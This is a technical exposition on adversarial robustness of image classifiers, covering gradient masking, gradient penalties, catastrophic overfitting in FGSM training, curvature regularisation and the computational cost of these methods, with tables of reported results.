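Defensive distillation is a historical case of gradient masking. The defender trains a network with a high softmax temperature, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and uses the second at temperature 1. Suppose training at temperature 20 produces a margin of 5 after the logits are divided by the temperature, so the logits themselves differ by 100. At temperature 1, the wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The loss gradient is proportional to that number, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store accurately, so the gradient signs that FGSM uses are unreliable.

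Dividing the logits of a distilled network by 100 before computing the loss gives the attacker a usable gradient again without changing any prediction. The scale of the logits affects the gradient but not the decision boundary, so attacks transferred from other networks succeeded against distillation when direct attacks failed.

Many later defences had the same weakness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of nine. They use "obfuscated gradients" for defences that make standard gradient-based attacks fail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds:

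- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because a step in the model is not differentiable. The discrete codes of thermometer encoding have this effect.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often arise when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which creates a very deep computation.

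An attacker can often get around gradient masking caused by a non-differentiable step by replacing that step with a smooth approximation, and masking caused by randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws.

A gradient penalty rewards gradients near zero at the training images, although it adds no discrete step, randomness or extra depth. The one-dimensional example satisfies the penalty almost perfectly. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that researchers have become sceptical of defences based on small gradients, and offer several kinds of evidence that their own networks do not mask gradients.

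### What the tests can exclude

Two of Finlay and Oberman's four attacks, the gradient-free one and the one that starts from the misclassified side, do not depend on the gradient at the clean image. PGD missed the smallest perturbation on some images, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness. PGD can miss the closest adversarial example on any network, so these misses alone are not a sign of masking.

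They also sampled the loss away from the images. On CIFAR-10, their stronger L2 penalty reduced the largest gradient norm from 122 to 1.33, and the largest error of the linear approximation, for L2 perturbations of size 0.5, from 1.80 to 0.02. A network that was flat only at the images would have kept a large error. However, sampling can miss the rare steep directions that an attacker searches for.

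Their strongest evidence comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, this guarantees that no L2 perturbation below some size can change the result of the vote, whatever the attack. At a size of 0.5, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate was 63% for the penalised network and 92% for the undefended one. It was 43% for a network that other researchers had trained adversarially for smoothing.

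This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, whereas the attacks targeted the network itself. It also covers only small distances. At an L2 size of 1.0, the penalised network's error bound was 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of 1.74. At that size, the evidence against gradient masking is that attacks failed, which rules out only the adversarial examples those attacks would have found.

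Finlay and Oberman suggest that their finite-difference penalty also helps. It compares the loss at the image with the loss at a point 0.01 away in the gradient direction, so it also responds to a rise in loss that begins a short distance from the image. However, 0.01 is an L2 distance, which changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.00018 if spread evenly. An attack of 8/255 moves each value 174 times as far.

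### Why ReLU networks are a hard case

The flat-then-steep loss is easy to build from ReLUs, because the slope of a ReLU network can jump wherever a unit switches on.

ReLUs also make the penalty harder to minimise. For example, a unit that outputs 3·max(0, 2x + b) has a slope with respect to x of 6 when 2x + b is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its squared slope is either 36 or 0. A slight change in b usually leaves the squared slope unchanged, so double backpropagation gives a derivative of zero with respect to b. But an update that switches the unit on raises the penalty from 0 to 36, and the derivative does not reflect this jump.

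Smooth activation functions avoid this. GeLU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input, and SiLU multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input. If the unit uses GeLU instead, the squared slope is 9 when 2x + b is 0 and 12.1 when it is 0.1. The penalty then has a nonzero derivative with respect to b, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty by adjusting b.

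Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how much the choice of activation function matters. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLUs or SiLUs. This reduced its clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained it for three epochs, and they trained the ReLU version for three more epochs as well. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD, using the same recipe, and tested them against AutoAttack at 4/255.

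| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy when training with the input-gradient penalty, but only one point with adversarial training. With GeLU, the penalised network came within 2.6 points of the adversarially trained one.

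The ReLU network's low clean accuracy suggests that it failed mainly because of optimisation. A network with masked gradients would have classified clean images well and appeared robust to weak attacks, but this one misclassified 83% of clean images. Of the images it classified correctly, it still classified 40% correctly under AutoAttack, not far below the 50% for the GeLU network. The penalty seems to have flattened the loss but kept the network from learning the task.

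Good solutions exist for this architecture. The public adversarially trained ResNet-50 uses ReLUs and has both reasonable clean accuracy and small loss gradients. Finlay and Oberman also trained accurate ReLU networks with their finite-difference penalty, though their penalty may have been weaker in effect.

The penalty's sensitivity to the optimiser and the initial learning rate also suggests that the difficulty lies in training. Even networks with smooth activations needed an adaptive optimiser and a warm-up learning rate of only about 10⁻⁵. It would be useful to test this further by applying the penalty to a ReLU network already made robust by adversarial training. If the network kept its accuracy, the difficulty would lie in reaching such weights from an ordinary starting point.

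### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can fail in nearly the opposite way, with a loss that is steep at the image but comes back down before the end of the step. Suppose that for t between 0 and ε,

L(t) = 0.1 + 3 sin(πt/ε)

FGSM moves in one step to t = ε, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the original image. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches t = ε/2 after two steps and finds a loss of 3.1. Training on the FGSM image would not lower this peak. A gradient penalty would be large, however, because the slope at the original image is about 600 for ε = 4/255. The first-order equivalence between FGSM training and an L1 gradient penalty therefore does not hold here.

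Networks can enter this state abruptly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

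FGSM finds the best L-infinity attack if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed range. To measure how close the gradient is to constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the cosine of the angle between ∇L(x) and ∇L(x + η), where η is uniform noise of up to ε in each input value. They call the average of this cosine *gradient alignment*. It is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

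The collapse occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. On clean images, this filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it stayed off. Slight noise switched almost half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deeper networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

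Eric Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point and suggested that this helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason. The random start shortens the average perturbation, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. At ε = 8/255, with early stopping, plain FGSM gave 36.35% accuracy under PGD and the random start gave 45.60%. Shortening plain FGSM's step to 7/255 gave 45.35% without any randomness. The random start only raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and training still failed beyond that.

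Larger networks are affected too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet using FGSM with a random start, and it collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network with the gradient penalty did not collapse, and was already 0.8 points more robust just before the FGSM network failed.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

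Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds to the FGSM training loss a multiple of

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Rescaling the gradient does not change this term, so unlike a norm penalty, it does not constrain the gradient's size. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, at the perturbation size used in training.

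| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

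GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes, and at 16/255 it also prevented the failures seen in some runs of two-step PGD training. It did not help where training was already stable. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The drop at 8/255 was about three points, which is typical of AutoAttack on other defences and no particular sign of gradient masking.

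On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, adding a random start reduced accuracy under PGD from 20.6% to 0.1%. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with other random seeds.

### Rival explanations of the collapse

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. The remedies differ partly because their designers disagree about the cause.

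*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on training examples for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the collapse, and the paper reports that a penalty discouraging them eliminates it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger, in this case the FGSM perturbation. The perturbation could carry information about the correct class, because FGSM computes it from the label. This would fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy on FGSM images was 86.7%, about as high as clean accuracy.

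In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights maintained 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout this period.

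Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this path, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average. This is compatible with the sine example, in which the loss is low at the FGSM image regardless of its values between the original image and the FGSM image.

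Pan's remedy is to reset the network to its averaged weights when its accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. The table compares Pan's results with those from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

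| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET, a strong earlier one-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

FGSM does better here than in the previous table because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. One-step training can evidently match a multi-step baseline, and GradAlign is no longer among the strongest one-step methods. It is less clear how much the resets contribute. They occurred in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10 and never on the other two datasets. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

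The benchmark also casts doubt on claims that the problem is solved. A version of the method that discourages abnormal training examples averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

Pan's measurements also show that an iterative attack with few, small steps can be as misleading as FGSM when testing for masking. After the collapse, the network's accuracy was 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD made it misclassify most images.

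### Penalising curvature

Curvature regularisation targets the change in the gradient near each image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a strong correlation between low curvature and robustness, and proposed a penalty called CURE. As *The Dark Side* (2022), a study of machine learning for chip design, explains, CURE approximates the second derivatives of the loss by comparing two gradients:

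‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Here z is a direction based on the loss gradient and h is a small distance. If z has length one and the loss has curvature C along it, the gradient's component along z changes by about Ch, so the penalty is at least about C²h². This penalises changes in both the gradient's direction and its size, whereas GradAlign penalises only changes in direction.

At first sight, low curvature should not be enough, because a steep linear function has no curvature and is easy to attack. The missing condition is that cross-entropy cannot be negative. Suppose the loss is exactly linear within the attack range. Its lowest value there is L(x) − ε‖∇L‖_*, which must be at least zero, so ε‖∇L‖_* is at most L(x). The highest value is then at most 2L(x). If the linear approximation has an error of up to ρ, the same argument gives

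highest loss ≤ 2L(x) + 2ρ

With L(x) = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, no attack can raise the loss above 0.3, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 74%. A low training loss and low curvature therefore imply a small gradient. This also explains why making networks more linear should help even though earlier work blamed their linearity for adversarial examples, a question that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raise.

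In practice, the penalty covers only one direction. In the flat-then-steep example, the gradient at the image points away from the steep side, so a comparison along the gradient shows no change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE's performance as comparable to adversarial training, but later baselines did better. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD. FGSM training with a random start had 45.1% and ten-step PGD training had 50.0%, both tested under a stronger attack.

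Training can also reduce curvature without an explicit curvature term in the loss. In the Swin experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the largest curvature of the loss at clean images averaged about 10⁶ for the standard network, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within 4/255 of an image. The penalty reduced the average departure by a factor of about 190, and adversarial training by about 430. The penalised network's loss was thus nearly as flat as the adversarially trained network's at clean images, but less linear around them.

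### Features that matter to other classes

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object that penalising one class's gradient leaves class-specific non-robust features in place. They call a feature non-robust if its effect on the logits varies between images or classes.

A classifier can be treated as a probability model in which exp(z_i) is proportional to the density of images with label i. The gradient ∇z_i is then the gradient of that class's log density, and penalising it smooths only that density. If the correct logit has gradient (1, 0) and a rival has gradient (0, 5), a penalty on the correct logit's gradient depends only on its norm of 1. It does not account for the second input feature, which an attacker would exploit most.

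The loss gradient includes the rival classes but weights each by its probability. If the rival has a probability of 0.01, the loss gradient in this example is (−0.01, 0.05), so the objection still applies to confident predictions.

Yang and colleagues propose penalising the gradient of the density summed over all classes:

∇ log Σ_j exp(z_j) = Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

This does not fully solve the problem either. For the confident prediction above, the sum is (0.99, 0.05), almost the same as the gradient of the correct logit alone. If two equally probable classes have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the sum is zero even though the first input coordinate strongly affects the prediction.

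The experiment used BlockMNIST, where each image contains a handwritten digit and a block with an irrelevant pattern, one above the other in random order. It measured how much the network relies on the block with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Lower reliance is better. Both attacks are 20-step PGD.

| Training | Reliance on the block | Accuracy, L2 attack | Accuracy, L-infinity attack | Clean accuracy |
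|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 73.57% | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 83.46% | 21.14% | 94.56% |
| Penalty on second derivatives | 4.258 | 80.06% | 0.00% | 98.48% |
| Penalty by Yang and colleagues | 2.259 | 85.41% | 29.36% | 93.05% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 3.324 | 87.48% | 0.00% | 99.02% |
| PGD adversarial training | 2.313 | 92.75% | 28.05% | 98.97% |

The input-gradient penalty made the network harder to attack but reduced its reliance on the block by only 5%, compared with 38% for the new penalty. This supports the objection and means that adversarial robustness does not prove that a network ignores irrelevant features. However, the measure of reliance grows with the scale of the logits, so smaller logits could explain part of any reduction.

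Results on photographs are mixed. In a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour correlates with gender, and networks tend to misclassify blond men. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 49.9% for the standard network, 82.7% with the ordinary input-gradient penalty and 85.6% with the new penalty, so the ordinary penalty evidently removed much of the reliance on gender. On Waterbirds, which places birds on misleading land or water backgrounds, the ordinary penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, and the new one left it about the same at 63.8%. An input-gradient penalty can therefore reduce reliance on a misleading feature, but not dependably.

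### Larger perturbations and other norms

Methods that rely on the gradient near the image perform worse relative to multi-step adversarial training as ε grows. The penalised Swin showed this pattern. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, all the methods performed almost equally well up to ε = 6/255, but FGSM with GradAlign trailed ten-step PGD training by 2.5 points at 8/255 and by 4.4 points at 16/255.

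Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the loss of both networks from clean images towards attacked ones. Very close to the clean image, the adversarially trained Swin had the higher loss. Farther out, the penalised Swin had the higher loss, with a larger gradient and more curvature. The penalised Swin's loss is a much milder form of the flat-then-steep loss, which explains how the two networks can have the same average gradient norm at clean images but different robust accuracy. The researchers suggest that the penalty may overfit to the clean images.

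Protection against attacks in one norm may also fail to carry over to another. On BlockMNIST, the second-derivative penalty, which used an L2 norm, raised accuracy under the L2 attack by 6.5 points but left it at zero under the L-infinity attack. The input-gradient penalty also used an L2 norm but helped against both attacks, so a norm mismatch does not always prevent protection. FGSM training had the second-highest accuracy under the L2 attack but 0.00% under the L-infinity attack, the kind it had trained on, which looks like catastrophic overfitting.

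The risk is greatest for large images, where the L1 and L2 norms of a gradient can differ most. Finlay and Oberman's stronger L2 penalty on ImageNet reduced the average L2 norm of the loss gradient from 1.12 to 0.27. With 150,528 inputs, a gradient with an L2 norm of 0.27 can have an L1 norm of up to 105. To first order, an L-infinity attack could then raise the loss by up to 0.82 at 2/255 and 3.3 at 8/255. Their loss gap is never more than 1, so the L2 penalty does not rule out a changed prediction at 8/255, even if the loss is perfectly linear.

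## What the gradients cost to compute

Gradient penalties protect less well than multi-step adversarial training against larger attacks, so the main argument for them is that they take less computation. Passes through the network account for most of the computation in training. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss for a batch of images, and a backward pass computes derivatives of the loss. Counting the passes per batch gives a rough comparison between methods.

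### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes two passes, one forward and one backward. Each step of PGD also takes two, because it needs the loss and its input gradient. The weight update on the finished adversarial examples takes two more, so adversarial training with n steps takes

2(n + 1)

passes. That is 4 for one step, 8 for three and 16 for seven.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for the gradient penalty. Two compute the loss and the input gradient, which leaves three for differentiating the penalised loss with respect to the weights. Ordinary training needs only one pass to compute the weight gradient. The extra two are presumably needed to backpropagate through the backward pass as well as the forward one.

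They also timed the three methods on a Swin-B, using eight V100 GPUs at full numerical precision. The last column is arithmetic.

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 0.375 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 0.370 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, three steps) | 8 | 2.943 | 0.368 |

Each pass takes nearly the same time, so the number of passes predicts training time well for this network. Training with the penalty takes 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as three-step adversarial training.

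At 0.37 seconds per pass, adversarial training would take about 1.5 seconds per batch with one step and 5.9 seconds with seven. Training with the penalty is therefore faster than adversarial training with two or more steps, but slower than one-step training. The comparison with one-step training matters because the best one-step methods now come close to multi-step training on small images. But some safeguards against catastrophic overfitting add passes. GradAlign, for example, needs a second input gradient and double backpropagation.

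The starting point affects total training time even more. Starting from a pretrained network cut a full Swin-B run from about three weeks to one, regardless of the method used afterwards.

### The memory cost of double backpropagation

Ordinary training stores each layer's output during the forward pass and frees it once the backward pass has used it. The backward pass also computes a gradient at every layer, but it can discard each gradient after using it to compute the next.

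Double backpropagation has to store the gradients from the backward pass as well as the layer outputs. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the backward pass multiplies the gradient g from the layer above by Wᵀ. The penalty depends on Wᵀg, so its derivative with respect to W contains g, and the software must store g until it computes that derivative. Since g is as large as the layer's output, the memory for stored values can roughly double, for example from 10 GB to 20 GB for a batch. The weights need no more space than before, so total memory grows by less than a factor of two.

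PGD training doesn't need this extra memory, because after each attack step it can discard everything it computed except the altered images. Its peak memory is about the same as for ordinary training, however many steps it takes. The penalty takes less time than multi-step PGD but needs more memory.

### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks, and they replaced it with a finite difference. The loss rises at a rate of ∇L·d along a direction d of length one. If d is the normalised gradient, ∇L/‖∇L‖₂, this rate equals ‖∇L‖₂. Moving the image a short distance h in that direction and dividing the rise in loss by h therefore gives

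‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

In the two-input example with margin 0.35, d is (−0.6, 0.8). A step of h = 0.01 lowers the margin to 0.30 and raises the loss from 0.5334 to 0.5544. The estimated squared norm is 4.40, while the true value is 4.27; they differ because of the curvature of the loss. In general, the error in the estimated rate is at most ω(h)/h, where ω is the modulus of continuity. Normalising the gradient keeps the step short, since a raw step h∇L would be 100 times as long for a gradient of norm 100.

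One training update works as follows.

1. Compute the loss and its input gradient, and normalise the gradient to get d.
2. Fix d as a constant and move the image to x + hd.
3. Compute the loss there and form the squared difference above.
4. Add λ times this penalty to the loss at x, and backpropagate to the weights in the usual way.

The direction d depends on the weights because it comes from the network's gradient, and differentiating through it would bring back the double backpropagation that the method is meant to avoid. Treating d as a constant introduces almost no error. The derivative of ∇L·d with respect to the weights has one term from the change in ∇L and another from the change in d. Since d always has length one, a small change in the weights can only move it perpendicular to itself. Because d points along ∇L, this movement is also perpendicular to ∇L, so the second term is zero.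 With a finite h, the second term is only approximately zero, because the gradient may change direction between x and x + hd.

By the same count as before, this method also takes five passes: two forward passes, at x and at x + hd, one backward pass to the pixels, and two backward passes from the losses to the weights. Even so, Finlay and Oberman found it about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that deep-learning software handles ordinary passes more efficiently than second derivatives.

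The memory saving depends on how the software processes the two batches. If it backpropagates both losses together, it has to store the layer outputs for both batches, which takes about as much memory as double backpropagation. If it processes the batches one after the other, peak memory stays near the level of ordinary training, but it needs a sixth pass to recompute the outputs at x.

#### The version for L-infinity attacks

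For L-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman use the direction sign(∇L)/√N, where N is the number of input values. This direction also has length one. The rate of increase is then ‖∇L‖₁/√N, and its square is

‖∇L‖₁² / N

The result is the squared L1 norm divided by N, though they describe it as an approximation of the squared L1 norm itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so λ = 1 puts a weight of 1/3,072 on the squared L1 norm.

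This quantity never exceeds the squared L2 norm, so the sign-based penalty is weaker than the L2 penalty at the same λ. In the two-input example, it is 4.19, while the squared L2 norm is 4.27. The difference can be much larger when a few pixels dominate the gradient. This may help explain why, at λ = 1, the clean error on CIFAR-10 was 9.02% with the sign-based penalty but 20.31% with the L2 penalty.

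#### Training times

Finlay and Oberman trained their CIFAR-10 networks on one consumer GPU and their ImageNet networks on four. The last column is arithmetic.

| Training | Hours | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2.06 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, finite-difference penalties | 5.08 to 5.22 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 10.82 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 12.10 | 5.9 |
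| ImageNet, ordinary | 20.30 | 1 |
| ImageNet, finite-difference penalties | 32.60 to 33.87 | 1.6 to 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as expected from using five passes instead of two. By the same count, seven-step adversarial training should take eight times as long, but it took less than six. A likely reason is that a backward pass that goes only to the pixels can skip the derivatives for the weights. Ordinary training needs about three matrix multiplications per layer, and each attack step adds two, so seven steps bring the total to 17, or 5.7 times as many. The Swin-B timings show no such saving. The timings are also rough, since the two adversarial runs took the same number of steps but their times differed by 12%.

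On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time by 61% to 67%, somewhat more than the 50% in Finlay and Oberman's summary. The increase is still smaller than expected from the number of passes, perhaps because loading and preparing the images took a fixed share of the time. They report that earlier groups had used dozens or hundreds of GPUs for more than a week for multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet.

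### The Jacobian from random projections

Each backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, so one pass gives the whole input gradient of the loss. The Jacobian has a row for each logit, and each row needs its own backward pass. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, computing the exact Jacobian for one batch on the Swin-B would take about six minutes at 0.37 seconds per pass, compared with 0.75 seconds for an ordinary training step.

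Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by backpropagating from a random combination of the logits. For each image, they draw a vector v of length one, with one entry per class and every direction equally likely. The product v·z is a single number, and one backward pass gives its input gradient, Jᵀv. The squared length of this gradient is

‖Jᵀv‖₂² = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j (∇z_i·∇z_j)

Two different entries of v have opposite signs as often as they have the same sign, so the terms with i ≠ j average to zero. The squared entries sum to one, and all K of them have the same distribution, so each averages 1/K. The average of the whole expression is therefore ‖J‖_F²/K, and

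K‖Jᵀv‖₂²

is an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm. The algorithm by Hoffman and colleagues includes the factor K, but their formula for averaging several random vectors leaves it out. Anyone who implements that formula as printed will get a penalty 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet.

An estimate of ‖J‖_F² from a single random unit vector v can be far off. For example, if two logits have gradients (1.5, −2) and (−1.5, 2), ‖J‖_F² is 12.5. The estimate is 12.5 if v is (1, 0), 25 if v is (0.71, −0.71), and 0 if v is (0.71, 0.71).

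To find the variance, one can rotate the logit space so that its axes lie along the eigenvectors of JJᵀ. Let s_i be the eigenvalues, which sum to ‖J‖_F². The estimate is then K Σ s_i v_i². For a random vector of length one, v_i⁴ averages 3/(K(K + 2)), and v_i²v_j² averages 1/(K(K + 2)) when i and j differ. Substituting these averages gives

variance = (2K Σ s_i² − 2‖J‖_F⁴) / (K + 2)

which agrees with the result that Hoffman and colleagues derive by a longer route. Divided by the square of the mean, the variance is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2). This is less than 2 for any number of classes. The worst case occurs when all the logit gradients lie along one line, as in the example. If they are all equally long and at right angles to each other, the variance is zero.

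With ten classes, the standard deviation of the estimate for one image can be as high as 122% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces it to about 12%. Hoffman and colleagues used batches of that size on MNIST, where training with one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact Jacobian. Using three vectors made no visible difference.

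The estimate suits the squared penalty better than Jakubovitz and Giryes's version, which takes a square root, because the square root of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 25, its square root averages 2.5, but the true norm is √12.5 ≈ 3.5.

Hoffman and colleagues found that training with one random vector took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network, and about twice as long for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the largest slowdown they observed. The method still uses double backpropagation, so it needs as much memory as a loss-gradient penalty. For fully connected networks, they also derived an exact formula for the penalty's derivative that needs no random vectors.

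### Other norms and less frequent penalties

Operator norms take more computation than the Frobenius norm because each is a maximum that has to be found by search. In the experiments by Tsyganov and colleagues, each multiplication by the Jacobian or its transpose took about as much computation as a backward pass. The Frobenius penalty needed one multiplication, the spectral and infinity penalties each needed three in sequence, and the two-to-infinity penalty needed five, four of which could run in parallel.

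The search can also give a wrong answer. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the two-to-infinity norm is 2, but an earlier iterative method returns 1 from about 30% of random starting points. Tsyganov and colleagues instead use random vectors with entries of +1 and −1 to estimate the lengths of all the rows at once. They then compute the exact length of the row with the largest estimate.

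They also found that applying the penalty only once every 50 updates still raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to one point and added negligible time. Even if a penalised update took five times as long as an ordinary one, this schedule would add only 8% to the total. But the test measured clean accuracy, so it does not show whether robustness would last through 49 updates without the penalty. A strong penalty conflicts with minimising the cross-entropy, so the updates in between might undo much of its effect.

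### Generating and storing altered inputs

FGSM training needs four passes even if it uses both clean and altered images. One forward and one backward pass on the clean images can supply both the input gradient for the attack and the weight gradients. The altered images then need another forward and backward pass.

Generating the altered images only once saves no computation compared with FGSM training on clean and altered images. With one altered copy per image, the dataset doubles and each epoch takes twice as long, which again comes to four passes per original image. Over 100 epochs, one-off augmentation with a single gradient step takes 402 passes per image, including two to generate the copy. FGSM training takes 400, and its examples are always computed from the current model.

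Generating the images once saves time only if the attack takes many steps. Seven steps of PGD take 14 passes per image, so the total for 100 epochs is 414, compared with 1,600 for seven-step adversarial training. Regenerating the images every ten epochs would raise the total to 540 and would reduce, but not remove, the problem of stale examples.

Storing an altered copy of the training set is a minor problem for small images but a larger one for ImageNet. At one byte per value, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take up about 154 MB, while ImageNet's 1.28 million at 224 by 224 pixels take up about 193 GB uncompressed. Ordinary augmentation also makes stored perturbations harder to reuse. It crops and recolours each image differently in every epoch, and a perturbation computed for one crop may have little effect on another. In the 2016 imitation procedure, obtaining the labels usually takes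 the most resources.

Several methods instead reduce the computation needed to generate fresh attacks. Tiana C. Johnson and Donsub Rim describe one in which the attack and the weight update share a backward pass, and another in which the repeated attack steps go through only the first layer.

### Training on fewer images

Training on fewer images also reduces computation. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces EasyCore, which selects images by the size of their loss gradients. EasyCore trains one network in the ordinary way and saves its weights after every epoch. It then computes the L2 norm of each image's loss gradient at every saved point, averages these norms for each image, and keeps the images with the lowest averages. These tend to be typical of their class, while images with high averages tend to be unusual or mislabelled. A network has to bend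 its decision boundary to fit those unusual or mislabelled images.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the selection with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for 18-layer residual networks.

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, random choice | CIFAR-10, EasyCore | CIFAR-100, random choice | CIFAR-100, EasyCore |
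|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.83% | 28.41% | 7.04% | 11.94% |
| 20% | 36.27% | 38.71% | 14.05% | 19.90% |
| 40% | 42.46% | 44.50% | 19.15% | 23.52% |
| 60% | 46.27% | 48.01% | 22.40% | 25.53% |

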